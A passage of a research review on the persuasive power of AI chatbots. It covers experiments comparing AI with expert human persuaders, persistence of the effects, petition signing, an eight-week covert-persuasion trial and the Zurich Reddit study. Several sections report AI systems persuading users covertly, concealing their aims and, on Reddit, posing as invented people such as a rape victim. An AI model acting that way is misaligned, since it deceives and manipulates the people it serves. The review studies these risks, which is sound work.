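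This difference is a reason not to apply one average to every issue. By late 2024 most Americans had firm opinions about Trump, but probably few had them about psychedelics. For one part of their project, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support so that participants had room to move in either direction. That is sensible for comparing models, but it means that an average of 9 or 10 points describes issues on which people are fairly easy to persuade. A threat model of a presidential election should start from an estimate nearer 2 or 3 points.

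Lin's chatbots were more persuasive with people who opposed their candidate than with existing supporters. They were also more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality. In every country the team studied, including Canada and Poland, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning candidates, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts.

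Vargiu and Nai note that the shift towards Harris or Trump is larger than the average effect of political advertising, which changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because the shift is measured in points on a scale of support, not in vote choices.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Whether 10 points is a lot also depends on what a person could achieve in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised version of a paper mentioned earlier, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and they compared every group with a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

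| Persuader | Background | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Included four world champions; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters (43 of the 56) | About eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
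| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best. None of them did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

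Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI models sent 294 words almost at once. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. This test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more.

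The chat website also slowed the humans down, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with ready-made answers would face neither restriction and might reduce the AI's advantage. That advantage would presumably also shrink wherever messages have to be short, as in a text-message campaign.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

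An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), seems to contradict these results. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single message, where an AI cannot use its speed. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular set-up. The review is a fair summary of how older models performed, but the 2026 experiments are a better guide to how persuasive a current model is in a long text conversation.

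### How long the change lasts

Researchers measure persistence by asking the same people again later. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) defines it as the later effect divided by the first one. Suppose that right after talking to a chatbot, people are 10 points closer to its position than a control group, and a month later they are 4 points closer. Persistence is then 4 divided by 10, or 40%.

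In the 2025 experiments, part of the effect remained after a month. Participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect, and about a third remained in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues.

The 40% is a group average. Every person might have kept 4 of their 10 points, or 40% of them might have kept all 10 while the rest returned to their old opinion. Coppock points out that the average cannot distinguish such cases. The difference matters for behaviour because a few people with a lasting change may be more likely to act on it than many with a slight one.

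A single follow-up also doesn't show how the effect changed beforehand or will change afterwards. The next table shows three hypothetical patterns that all start at 10 points and are at 4 points on day 30.

| Pattern | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decay: the same fraction disappears each day | 7.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Slowing decay: the daily loss gets smaller and smaller | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
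| Fast drop, then flat: 6 points fade within weeks and 4 stay | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

(The formulas are 10 × 0.4^(days/30), 10 × (1 + days)^−0.267 and 4 + 6 × 0.5^(days/4).)

The choice of pattern makes a large difference when people have the conversation repeatedly. Suppose someone has one such conversation a month for a year, and each adds 10 points. Immediately after the twelfth, the total shift is about 17 points under steady decay, because most of the effect of the earlier conversations has worn off. If 4 of the 10 points are permanent each time, the total is 54. A shift of 54 points is unrealistic, since people who have already moved have less room to move further, but the example shows how much a forecast can depend on a decay curve that nobody has measured.

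In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their contest between AI and human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

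About 14% of the AI's effect therefore survived, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 26%. Slowing decay would have left 22%, which is within that range. Steady decay at the rate in the table would have left nothing, and the flat pattern would have left 40%, both outside it. Coppock's own work also fits slowing decay. Across 18 survey experiments without AI, about half of the effect remained after ten days. But these figures come from different people, issues and messages, so they do not form a true decay curve. To measure one, researchers would have to question the same participants several times, or different random groups of them at different dates.

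Older research may explain the mixture of fast and slow decay. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) found that most of the effect of election advertising had a half-life of about four days, while a small part lasted at least six weeks. They suggest that most people form an opinion from whatever they remember when asked, so the effect fades as they forget the ads, while a minority judge each message as they receive it and can remember that judgement after forgetting the details.

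Coppock found that new information has longer-lasting effects than framing, which draws attention to something the person already knew. Chatbots rely heavily on information, so their effects might last longer than those of a slogan. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that the content of the belief may also make a difference. After two weeks, the influence of a chatbot that promoted duty-based morality had partly faded, while the influence of one that promoted judging actions by their results showed no clear decline. But only about 64 people talked to the second chatbot, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

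For some harms, it hardly matters how long the persuasion lasts. A person who transfers money to a fraudster during the conversation has already lost it, and a voter who talks to a chatbot on the morning of an election only has to stay persuaded until they vote that afternoon.

### From opinions to actions

The best evidence suggests that researchers can't work out from opinions alone whether people will act on a new opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 people in the UK talked to an AI about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the welfare of pigs. The researchers instructed the models to get a signature without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page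 and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4.

These effects are much bigger than the 5-point increase in petition signing in the Google DeepMind studies. Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison group, which read one-sided cards in the Google DeepMind studies but had an unrelated chat in the newer experiments. The chatbots in the newer experiments also had the explicit goal of getting people to sign.

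More surprisingly, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

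The strategies in the second experiment included asking people to plan when and how they would act, leading them through a series of small commitments, stirring up emotion, and giving them facts about the issue. All eight strategies increased signing. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among the others, had the largest effect at 23.7 percentage points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitments at 20.6. Giving facts had the smallest effect at 16.2, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. In both experiments, the versions of the conversation from which people reported learning more on average also changed opinions more, but people were no more likely to sign after them.

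A plausible reason is that persuasion and mobilisation affect different people. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of participants who did not already support the petition, but drew signatures mainly from existing supporters. Someone who already thinks that pigs deserve better treatment needs only a reason to sign, not a change of opinion.

The experiments compared so few versions of a chatbot that chance alone could hide a real correlation. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 in the first experiment and between −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. The missing correlation is also across versions, not individuals, so it doesn't show that people who change their minds fail to act on their new views. The poor performance of the fact-based strategy is stronger evidence, because it comes from a direct comparison of large groups.

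In the charity experiment from the contest with human persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, competed with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

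In this experiment, AI beat professional canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising money, but Hackenburg and colleagues used a different strategy for each. The models argued with facts about the issue to change opinions, while the model raising money explained what a small donation achieves, an approach that had worked in the earlier research on behaviour. Because the strategies differed, the experiment does not show that a chatbot's score on one task predicts its score on the other.

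Belief scores therefore give only a rough indication of whether a model can change behaviour. If a model moves opinions by 13 points, it is reasonable to suspect that someone could also use it to prompt action. But if a new version moves opinions by 9 points instead, its developer cannot conclude that the model has become less able to make people act. Tests that measure changes in belief will also miss threats that don't depend on them, such as a chatbot that encourages people who already hold an extreme view to act on it. The actions in these experiments were all easy and legal. Signing a petition takes a minute, so a 20-point increase in signatures gives no basis for predicting how many people a chatbot could talk into a violent protest.

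### Answers that participants think are wanted

Participants who have just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for higher taxes can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. People in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and some may have reported a change of opinion to be helpful. If this demand effect were large, much of the shift measured in these experiments would reflect politeness rather than changed beliefs.

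General research on surveys is reassuring about demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers expect. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five earlier designs with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This made no difference to the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently change them. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

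This reassurance may not fully carry over to chatbots. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays another explanation of Mummolo and Peterson's result: participants were too inattentive to notice what the researchers wanted. People who have typed replies to a chatbot for ten minutes have clearly been paying attention. Chatbot studies also tend to ask the same question before and after the conversation, which makes their purpose more obvious. Many researchers treat this practice as safe, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that the usual evidence for it consists of six experiments, all with people who answer surveys often.

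In the contest between AI and human persuaders, participants did not know which they were talking to, and both kinds of persuader argued openly for a position. A wish to please the researchers should therefore have raised both scores, so it can't easily explain why the AI did better. It could still have inflated both results. The follow-up after ten months is less open to this problem, because few people would remember what a researcher had wanted to hear, but it supports only the 1.9 points that were left. The other 11 may have been real changes that faded or polite answers that participants no longer felt a need to repeat, and we can't tell which from the data.

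Another approach is to study influence that people don't notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote about social media with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, although most were unaware that the assistant had an opinion. When the researchers asked what the study was about, most participants thought it concerned attitudes to social media or the use of writing tools. They had not guessed the hypothesis, so they could hardly have been trying to confirm it.

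Researchers can also estimate how much participants change their answers out of politeness. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes deliberately inducing this effect. In a chatbot study, researchers would tell one random group that they expect opinion scores to rise and another that they expect them to fall. If the two groups' answers differed by only one point, politeness could not account for a shift of 10 points.

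Petitions and donations reduce the risk of getting answers participants don't mean, since both require some sacrifice, but they don't remove it. Someone may give 20p of a bonus to charity because the researchers, who supplied the bonus, seem to want them to.

### Paid and attentive participants

Nearly all participants in these experiments came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, here about £12 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a writing test or an attention check. In the political part of the contest with human persuaders, participants had an average of four conversations each. The AI's advantage was also present in their first sessions, so practice does not explain it. However, people who sign up for repeated political discussions are not typical of the public.

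The averages are therefore estimates for people willing to read and reply. They probably describe that group fairly well, since most participants in the 2025 experiments stayed longer than they had to, and no more than 5% dropped out. It is unknown how many other people would behave the same way. The effects were much smaller in the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, which came closer to everyday use.

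The participants also heard only one side. In a real campaign, someone who talks to a chatbot may later hear the opposite case from a colleague or a rival chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues expect access to persuasive AI to favour rich organisations in some contests and small charities or activists in others. If two equally persuasive, opposing systems reach the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out, even if each would have been large alone.

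## How much of the effect remains when people use chatbots normally?

Most people use chatbots for help with tasks such as planning a trip or writing an email, and they aren't paid to discuss politics. The best evidence on persuasion in everyday use comes from the eight-week experiment that Velez and colleagues ran in the US in the summer and autumn of 2026. They compared a chatbot that slipped political arguments into ordinary conversations with one that argued openly in a single conversation. The chatbot that argued openly had about ten times the effect.

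### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers built an AI assistant with the usual features of a commercial chatbot, including web search and voice. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment to get to know it, and those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences.

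The researchers then divided 3,160 participants at random into three groups:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI).
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The open group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

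The assistant's hidden instruction was to add one or two passing sentences about UBI to conversations about jobs, money, taxes and similar subjects, at most once per conversation and only if a natural opening came up. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because they expected it to be an easy target. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to job losses caused by AI.

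The next table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) in brackets.

| Measure | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in an imaginary ballot, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

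In standard deviations, the covert effect was a little under a tenth of the open one. The covert estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, so the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to about a fifth. The ratio is even smaller in the ballot figures, 1 to 21, but the 1-point covert effect could easily be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no clear sign that one was building.

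Dropout is unlikely to explain the result, because 81% of each group answered the final survey. The models were also able to persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 paid volunteers, a single open conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The researchers registered their main analyses before they collected any results. They planned a second survey four weeks later to see whether the effect lasted, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

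### Rare exposure or weak persuasion?

The covert chatbot may have failed because it seldom got the chance to argue, in which case persuasion should increase as people bring more of their questions to chatbots. Or the brief remarks it did make may have had little effect, in which case more use of the same kind will make much less difference.

Opportunities were scarce. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. After five weeks, only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. They estimate that without these changes it would have taken another 11 weeks for 60% of the covert group to encounter the subject.

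Even when the assistant mentioned UBI, it did not always argue for its assigned side. When it was supposed to argue against UBI, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. It clearly argued its assigned side in at least one conversation with only 44% of the covert group, or about 51% of those who answered the final survey. From this, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD on people who received at least one such argument, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136.

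The tenfold gap therefore has two causes. The assistant's arguments reached only half the group, which halved the effect, and the remaining factor of about five comes from weaker persuasion among the people they did reach. If the assistant had reached everyone with the same brief remarks, the effect would have been about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect in the open conversation. If it had reached the same half of the group with arguments as strong as those in the open conversation, the effect would have been about 0.18 SD. On these figures, how forcefully a chatbot argues matters more than how many people it reaches. However, the 0.068 estimate is very uncertain, so this split is only a rough guide.

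Covert persuasion was weaker partly because the chatbot said less about UBI, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Its remarks were also an aside in a conversation about something else, so participants had little reason to think about them or to raise objections that the chatbot could answer.

Another possible reason is that people forgot the arguments. Researchers measured the open effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last read about UBI days or weeks before the survey. Among respondents who'd had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the whole group. This is consistent with the effect fading quickly. But only about one in nine openings led to a mention of UBI, so most can't have refreshed anyone's memory. These respondents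 may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to timing.

It is less clear whether repetition increases the effect. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's attitudes moved no further. This is only weak evidence against repetition. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third's extra conversation would have moved their attitudes by about 0.03 SD, the size of the study's main effect. The full sample was barely large enough to detect an effect that small, so a comparison between thirds of it would probably miss one. The experiment also can't show what happens after 20 or 50 persuasive conversations, because hardly anyone had that many.

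An earlier test on the same platform helps to show whether secrecy or brevity made the UBI arguments so weak. During the four weeks of familiarisation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, a hidden instruction told it to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other half got a balanced discussion. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on UBI, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference was no longer detectable. A chatbot with a hidden aim can therefore have a moderate effect when people discuss the subject at length, which suggests that secrecy alone does not explain the weak UBI result.

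### Did users notice?

Some people in the covert group suspected that the assistant was trying to persuade them, but only slightly more often than people in the control group, whose assistant was not. On a five-point scale, the covert group scored 0.13 points higher on whether the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher on whether it felt biased. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

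Velez and colleagues infer that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, since it could drive users away. The evidence is mixed. The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But these participants were paid weekly to stay, while an annoyed customer can switch to a rival.

Open persuasion raised the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade by 1.55 SD, compared with 0.13 SD for the covert version. Concealment reduced suspicion by a factor of about 12 and persuasion by a factor of about ten. The comparison is loose because one group rated a conversation that had just ended and the other rated an assistant they had used for weeks, but it gives no sign that a company can keep most of the persuasive effect while avoiding most of the suspicion.

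The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages that participants had sent to the covert assistant, and scored both sets of replies with a model that predicts what users prefer. The covert replies scored higher in 67% of cases. The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, which users and regulators could catch more easily. That conclusion is well supported for subjects that the chatbot has to bring up. The social media test gives less reason for confidence about subjects that users raise and want to discuss, because the chatbot can slant its answers to them without interrupting the conversation.

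### Strangers on Reddit

A second experiment outside the laboratory appears to point the other way. For *Can AI Change Your View?*, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People go there to state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they publicly award its author a "delta".

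Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers commented on 1,061 posts without revealing that an AI had written the replies. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, had another model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and published the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. The posts fell at random into three groups:

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
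|---|---|---|
| Based on the post alone | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Also based on the author's inferred age, gender, politics and so on | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Written by a model trained on past winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments, for comparison | 3% | 2% to 3% |

No user said they suspected that an AI was behind the accounts. Users weren't paid and didn't know about the experiment, so they can't have awarded the deltas to please a researcher.

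The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between types of AI reply, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. The human average includes hurried and careless comments, while the AI published only the best of 16 attempts. The researchers partly addressed this by ranking the AI against individual users, and its two more successful versions did better than at least 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. They also excluded 583 posts that were later deleted. Even if none of these had produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would have been about 7%, still more than double the human rate.

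The larger limitation is that everyone who posts on this forum has asked for counterarguments and promised to consider them, which makes them about as receptive as paid volunteers. The Zurich experiment therefore suggests that AI arguments still work when people don't know they are in a study. It didn't test people who use a chatbot for something else, such as finding a recipe, and a delta doesn't measure how far a view moved or whether the change lasted.

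The experiment also became notorious for its ethics. The researchers report that the university's ethics committee approved it and that one of them read every comment to make sure none was harmful or unethical. Yet the AI posed as a rape victim, as mentioned earlier, and Linch recounts that it also posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Forum users had not agreed to take part and could not have known that these people did not exist. The researchers intended to inform the community afterwards. They scrapped the study after a backlash, according to a news report that Linch cites.

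The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. An honest AI can't claim to have lived through an event and offer that experience as evidence. Users may have awarded some of the deltas for the invented experience rather than the argument, and the published figures don't separate the two. This hardly matters for a threat model of a dishonest actor, but it matters for estimating what a mainstream assistant could do under its own name.

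### Calls, adverts and text messages

Political campaigns can use AI to contact people directly instead of waiting for them to open a chatbot. Researchers from Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested this with phone calls, as the Russian newspaper Век reported in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). An AI voice system called about 4,300 American adults and argued for two to three minutes against their view of either defence spending or aid to the poor. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and the system used 14 synthetic voices.

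On average, people moved towards the position that the AI argued for, and they moved more on defence than on aid. The experiment was mainly designed to test whether a male voice would be more persuasive than a female one, and the researchers found no clear difference. The results do show that persuasion by chatbot is not limited to people who like to read and type. But the participants had agreed to take part and knew in advance that they would talk to an AI. In a real campaign, many people would not answer a call from an unknown number, and others would hang up.

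Evidence on how many people would engage voluntarily is thin, but all of it points to a small share. Researchers at Yale University bought Facebook adverts that offered $1 for a conversation about politics with an AI. The adverts reached 8,000 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages. A news feature in *Science* described the test in August 2026, and the Chinese site 虎嗅网 summarised the feature in *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026).

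Most people ignore most adverts, so this figure reflects the medium as well as the subject. Without a second advert to compare, such as one for a chat about cooking or a conversation with a human canvasser, we can't tell how much of the reluctance is about politics or AI. Text messages did only slightly better in a real election. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two to three of every 1,000 people contacted.

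*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a survey experiment on the reasons for such reluctance, with 1,800 people each in the US and the UK. Participants read about a campaign that wanted to talk to them about an issue they considered important. The researchers varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them and whether they would talk to a human or an AI, and found a penalty both for persuasion and for AI. They warn that AI outreach could face "significant exposure limits" and damage trust in political communication. However, participants only imagined the conversation, and people don't always behave as they predict.

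These rates can be combined with the results from UBI. Suppose that everyone who answered the Facebook advert had moved by 0.36 SD, as people did in the open conversation. Averaged over all 8,000 people who saw the advert, the shift would be about 0.003 SD. The covert assistant had ten times that effect on its users, because it reached about half of them, if only with a sentence or two. So a strong message that few people will listen to can have less effect overall than a weak one inside a product they already use. (A campaign would also consider the cost per persuaded voter, which could favour the advert.)

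### The argument from attention

Several researchers, including Simon, have concluded that attention, rather than persuasive skill, limits how much AI can change public opinion. Simon thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the problem of attention in their own experiments, since it is unclear whether people would sit through long, fact-filled conversations outside a survey.

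Tadepalli develops this into a general argument. People who join an experiment volunteer their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. A canvasser on a doorstep has to start talking before the door closes. If AI could overcome this obstacle, Tadepalli argues, its effects should by now be visible in elections and on social media, and they are not:

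- US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the 2026 midterms. About 90% of this came from Republicans, who lost badly. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective Republican persuasion late in the campaign should have produced an error in the other direction.
- In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.
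- The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

The low response rates and the UBI experiment are good evidence for the first half of the argument, about attention. The second half is weaker. An AI-generated advert is a single message, so its failure is weak evidence about conversations, which had larger effects in the laboratory. An election result also has too many causes to reveal a small one. If AI had moved the vote one percentage point towards Republicans, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden the effect.

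OpenAI can report only the influence operations it finds, and the clumsiest are probably the easiest to find. Readers probably also recognise the clumsiest fake accounts most easily. On r/ChangeMyView, AI accounts argued with people for four months without anyone voicing suspicion, so a person's failure to notice effective AI persuasion on the internet is weak evidence that there is none.

### When the chatbot already has people's attention

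The argument from attention is most convincing when a persuader has to approach strangers, and less so for a company whose assistant people already consult every day. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, expect chatbots to influence elections because people increasingly use them instead of search engines to find information. According to 虎嗅网, the *Science* feature made the similar point that many people already talk to AI by choice.

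How much this matters depends on what people talk about with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for how US conversations with Claude were divided among topics in the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms. The last column applies these shares to someone who has ten conversations a week.

| Subject | Share of conversations | Frequency at ten conversations a week |
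|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 30 a year |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | Two or three a year |
| Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% | One every 19 years |

These are averages, and a politically engaged minority probably accounts for much of the total. Even so, a company would likely have very few opportunities to influence users if it waited for them to ask how to vote, but many if it slanted its answers on all political subjects. Velez and colleagues point out that such a broad slant would also be easier to detect, because it would affect so many answers.

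UBI is also only one subject, and other kinds of influence could lose less of their effect in everyday use. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for a product to buy. Of those who used a search page, 22% chose a sponsored product, compared with 61% of those who talked to a chatbot that promoted such products. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share was 41%. Concealment thus removed about half of the chatbot's advantage over the search page, whereas on UBI the effect of covert persuasion was nine-tenths smaller than that of open persuasion. The loss was probably smaller for shopping because shoppers have already raised the subject and want a recommendation. Warning participants that the chatbot would promote certain products made little difference, as 56% still chose a sponsored product.

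The UBI experiment could overstate or understate how much chatbots change people's views in normal use. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections, and their payments and suggested topics probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use does. But they deliberately restrained their chatbot, and nobody had trained it to persuade. Participants had also used it for only a month when the arguments began, whereas some people may come to rely on an assistant over years, including emotionally.

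The lack of visible effects also offers little reassurance because the sample was too small to reliably detect small ones. With 2,566 respondents, the margin of error on the covert ballot result was nearly three percentage points either way. An experiment of the same design would need about 37,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of one point. An outside team could recruit that many people to use its own assistant, but only the company behind a popular chatbot can randomly vary what that chatbot's users see. Velez and colleagues recommend that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. Such audits could reveal an attempt at mass persuasion, but they could not measure how many people it had persuaded.

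## What harms could a short experiment fail to detect?

A larger version of the eight-week experiment could detect a small shift spread across all users. It could still miss harms that take longer to develop, come from software that never argues for anything, affect very few users, or depend on the decisions of a handful of officials. These are all reasons to suspect that laboratory results understate the risk, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

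### Weeks of conversation with a friendly chatbot

People who use an assistant every day may come to trust it and tell it more about themselves, which could make it more persuasive. Researchers have begun to test the early steps of this process by having people talk to the same chatbot for weeks.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard an AI model tried to befriend people. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the coldest were formal and impersonal. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered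 a final survey a month later.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0-to-100 scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew over the same period. Participants felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

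Averaged over the month, people who used a warm version scored 6 points higher on sadness at parting and nearly 3 points higher on reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice. Topic affected reliance more than warmth did. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who discussed UK policy, and in the fourth week the gap was 10 points.

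The trial also found a change in belief that a single session may not produce. After a month, users of the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious than users of the cold versions. In the single-conversation study, the difference was less than 1 point, which could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues infer that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. But the single conversation may have had an effect that wore off before the final survey, and the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

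Twenty-three percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. The published figures imply that about 28% would fit this pattern if wanting and liking changed independently, so the share is not alarming by itself. The comparison between versions is more informative, because about one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When warmth was combined with personal subjects, it was one more for every 11.

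More reassuringly, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), explains that the researchers compared three formats (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) and three types of task (personal, impersonal and open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

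None of the trial's assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely people may use it more. The trial could also have missed modest effects, because only about 110 people were assigned to each combination of chatbot and task.

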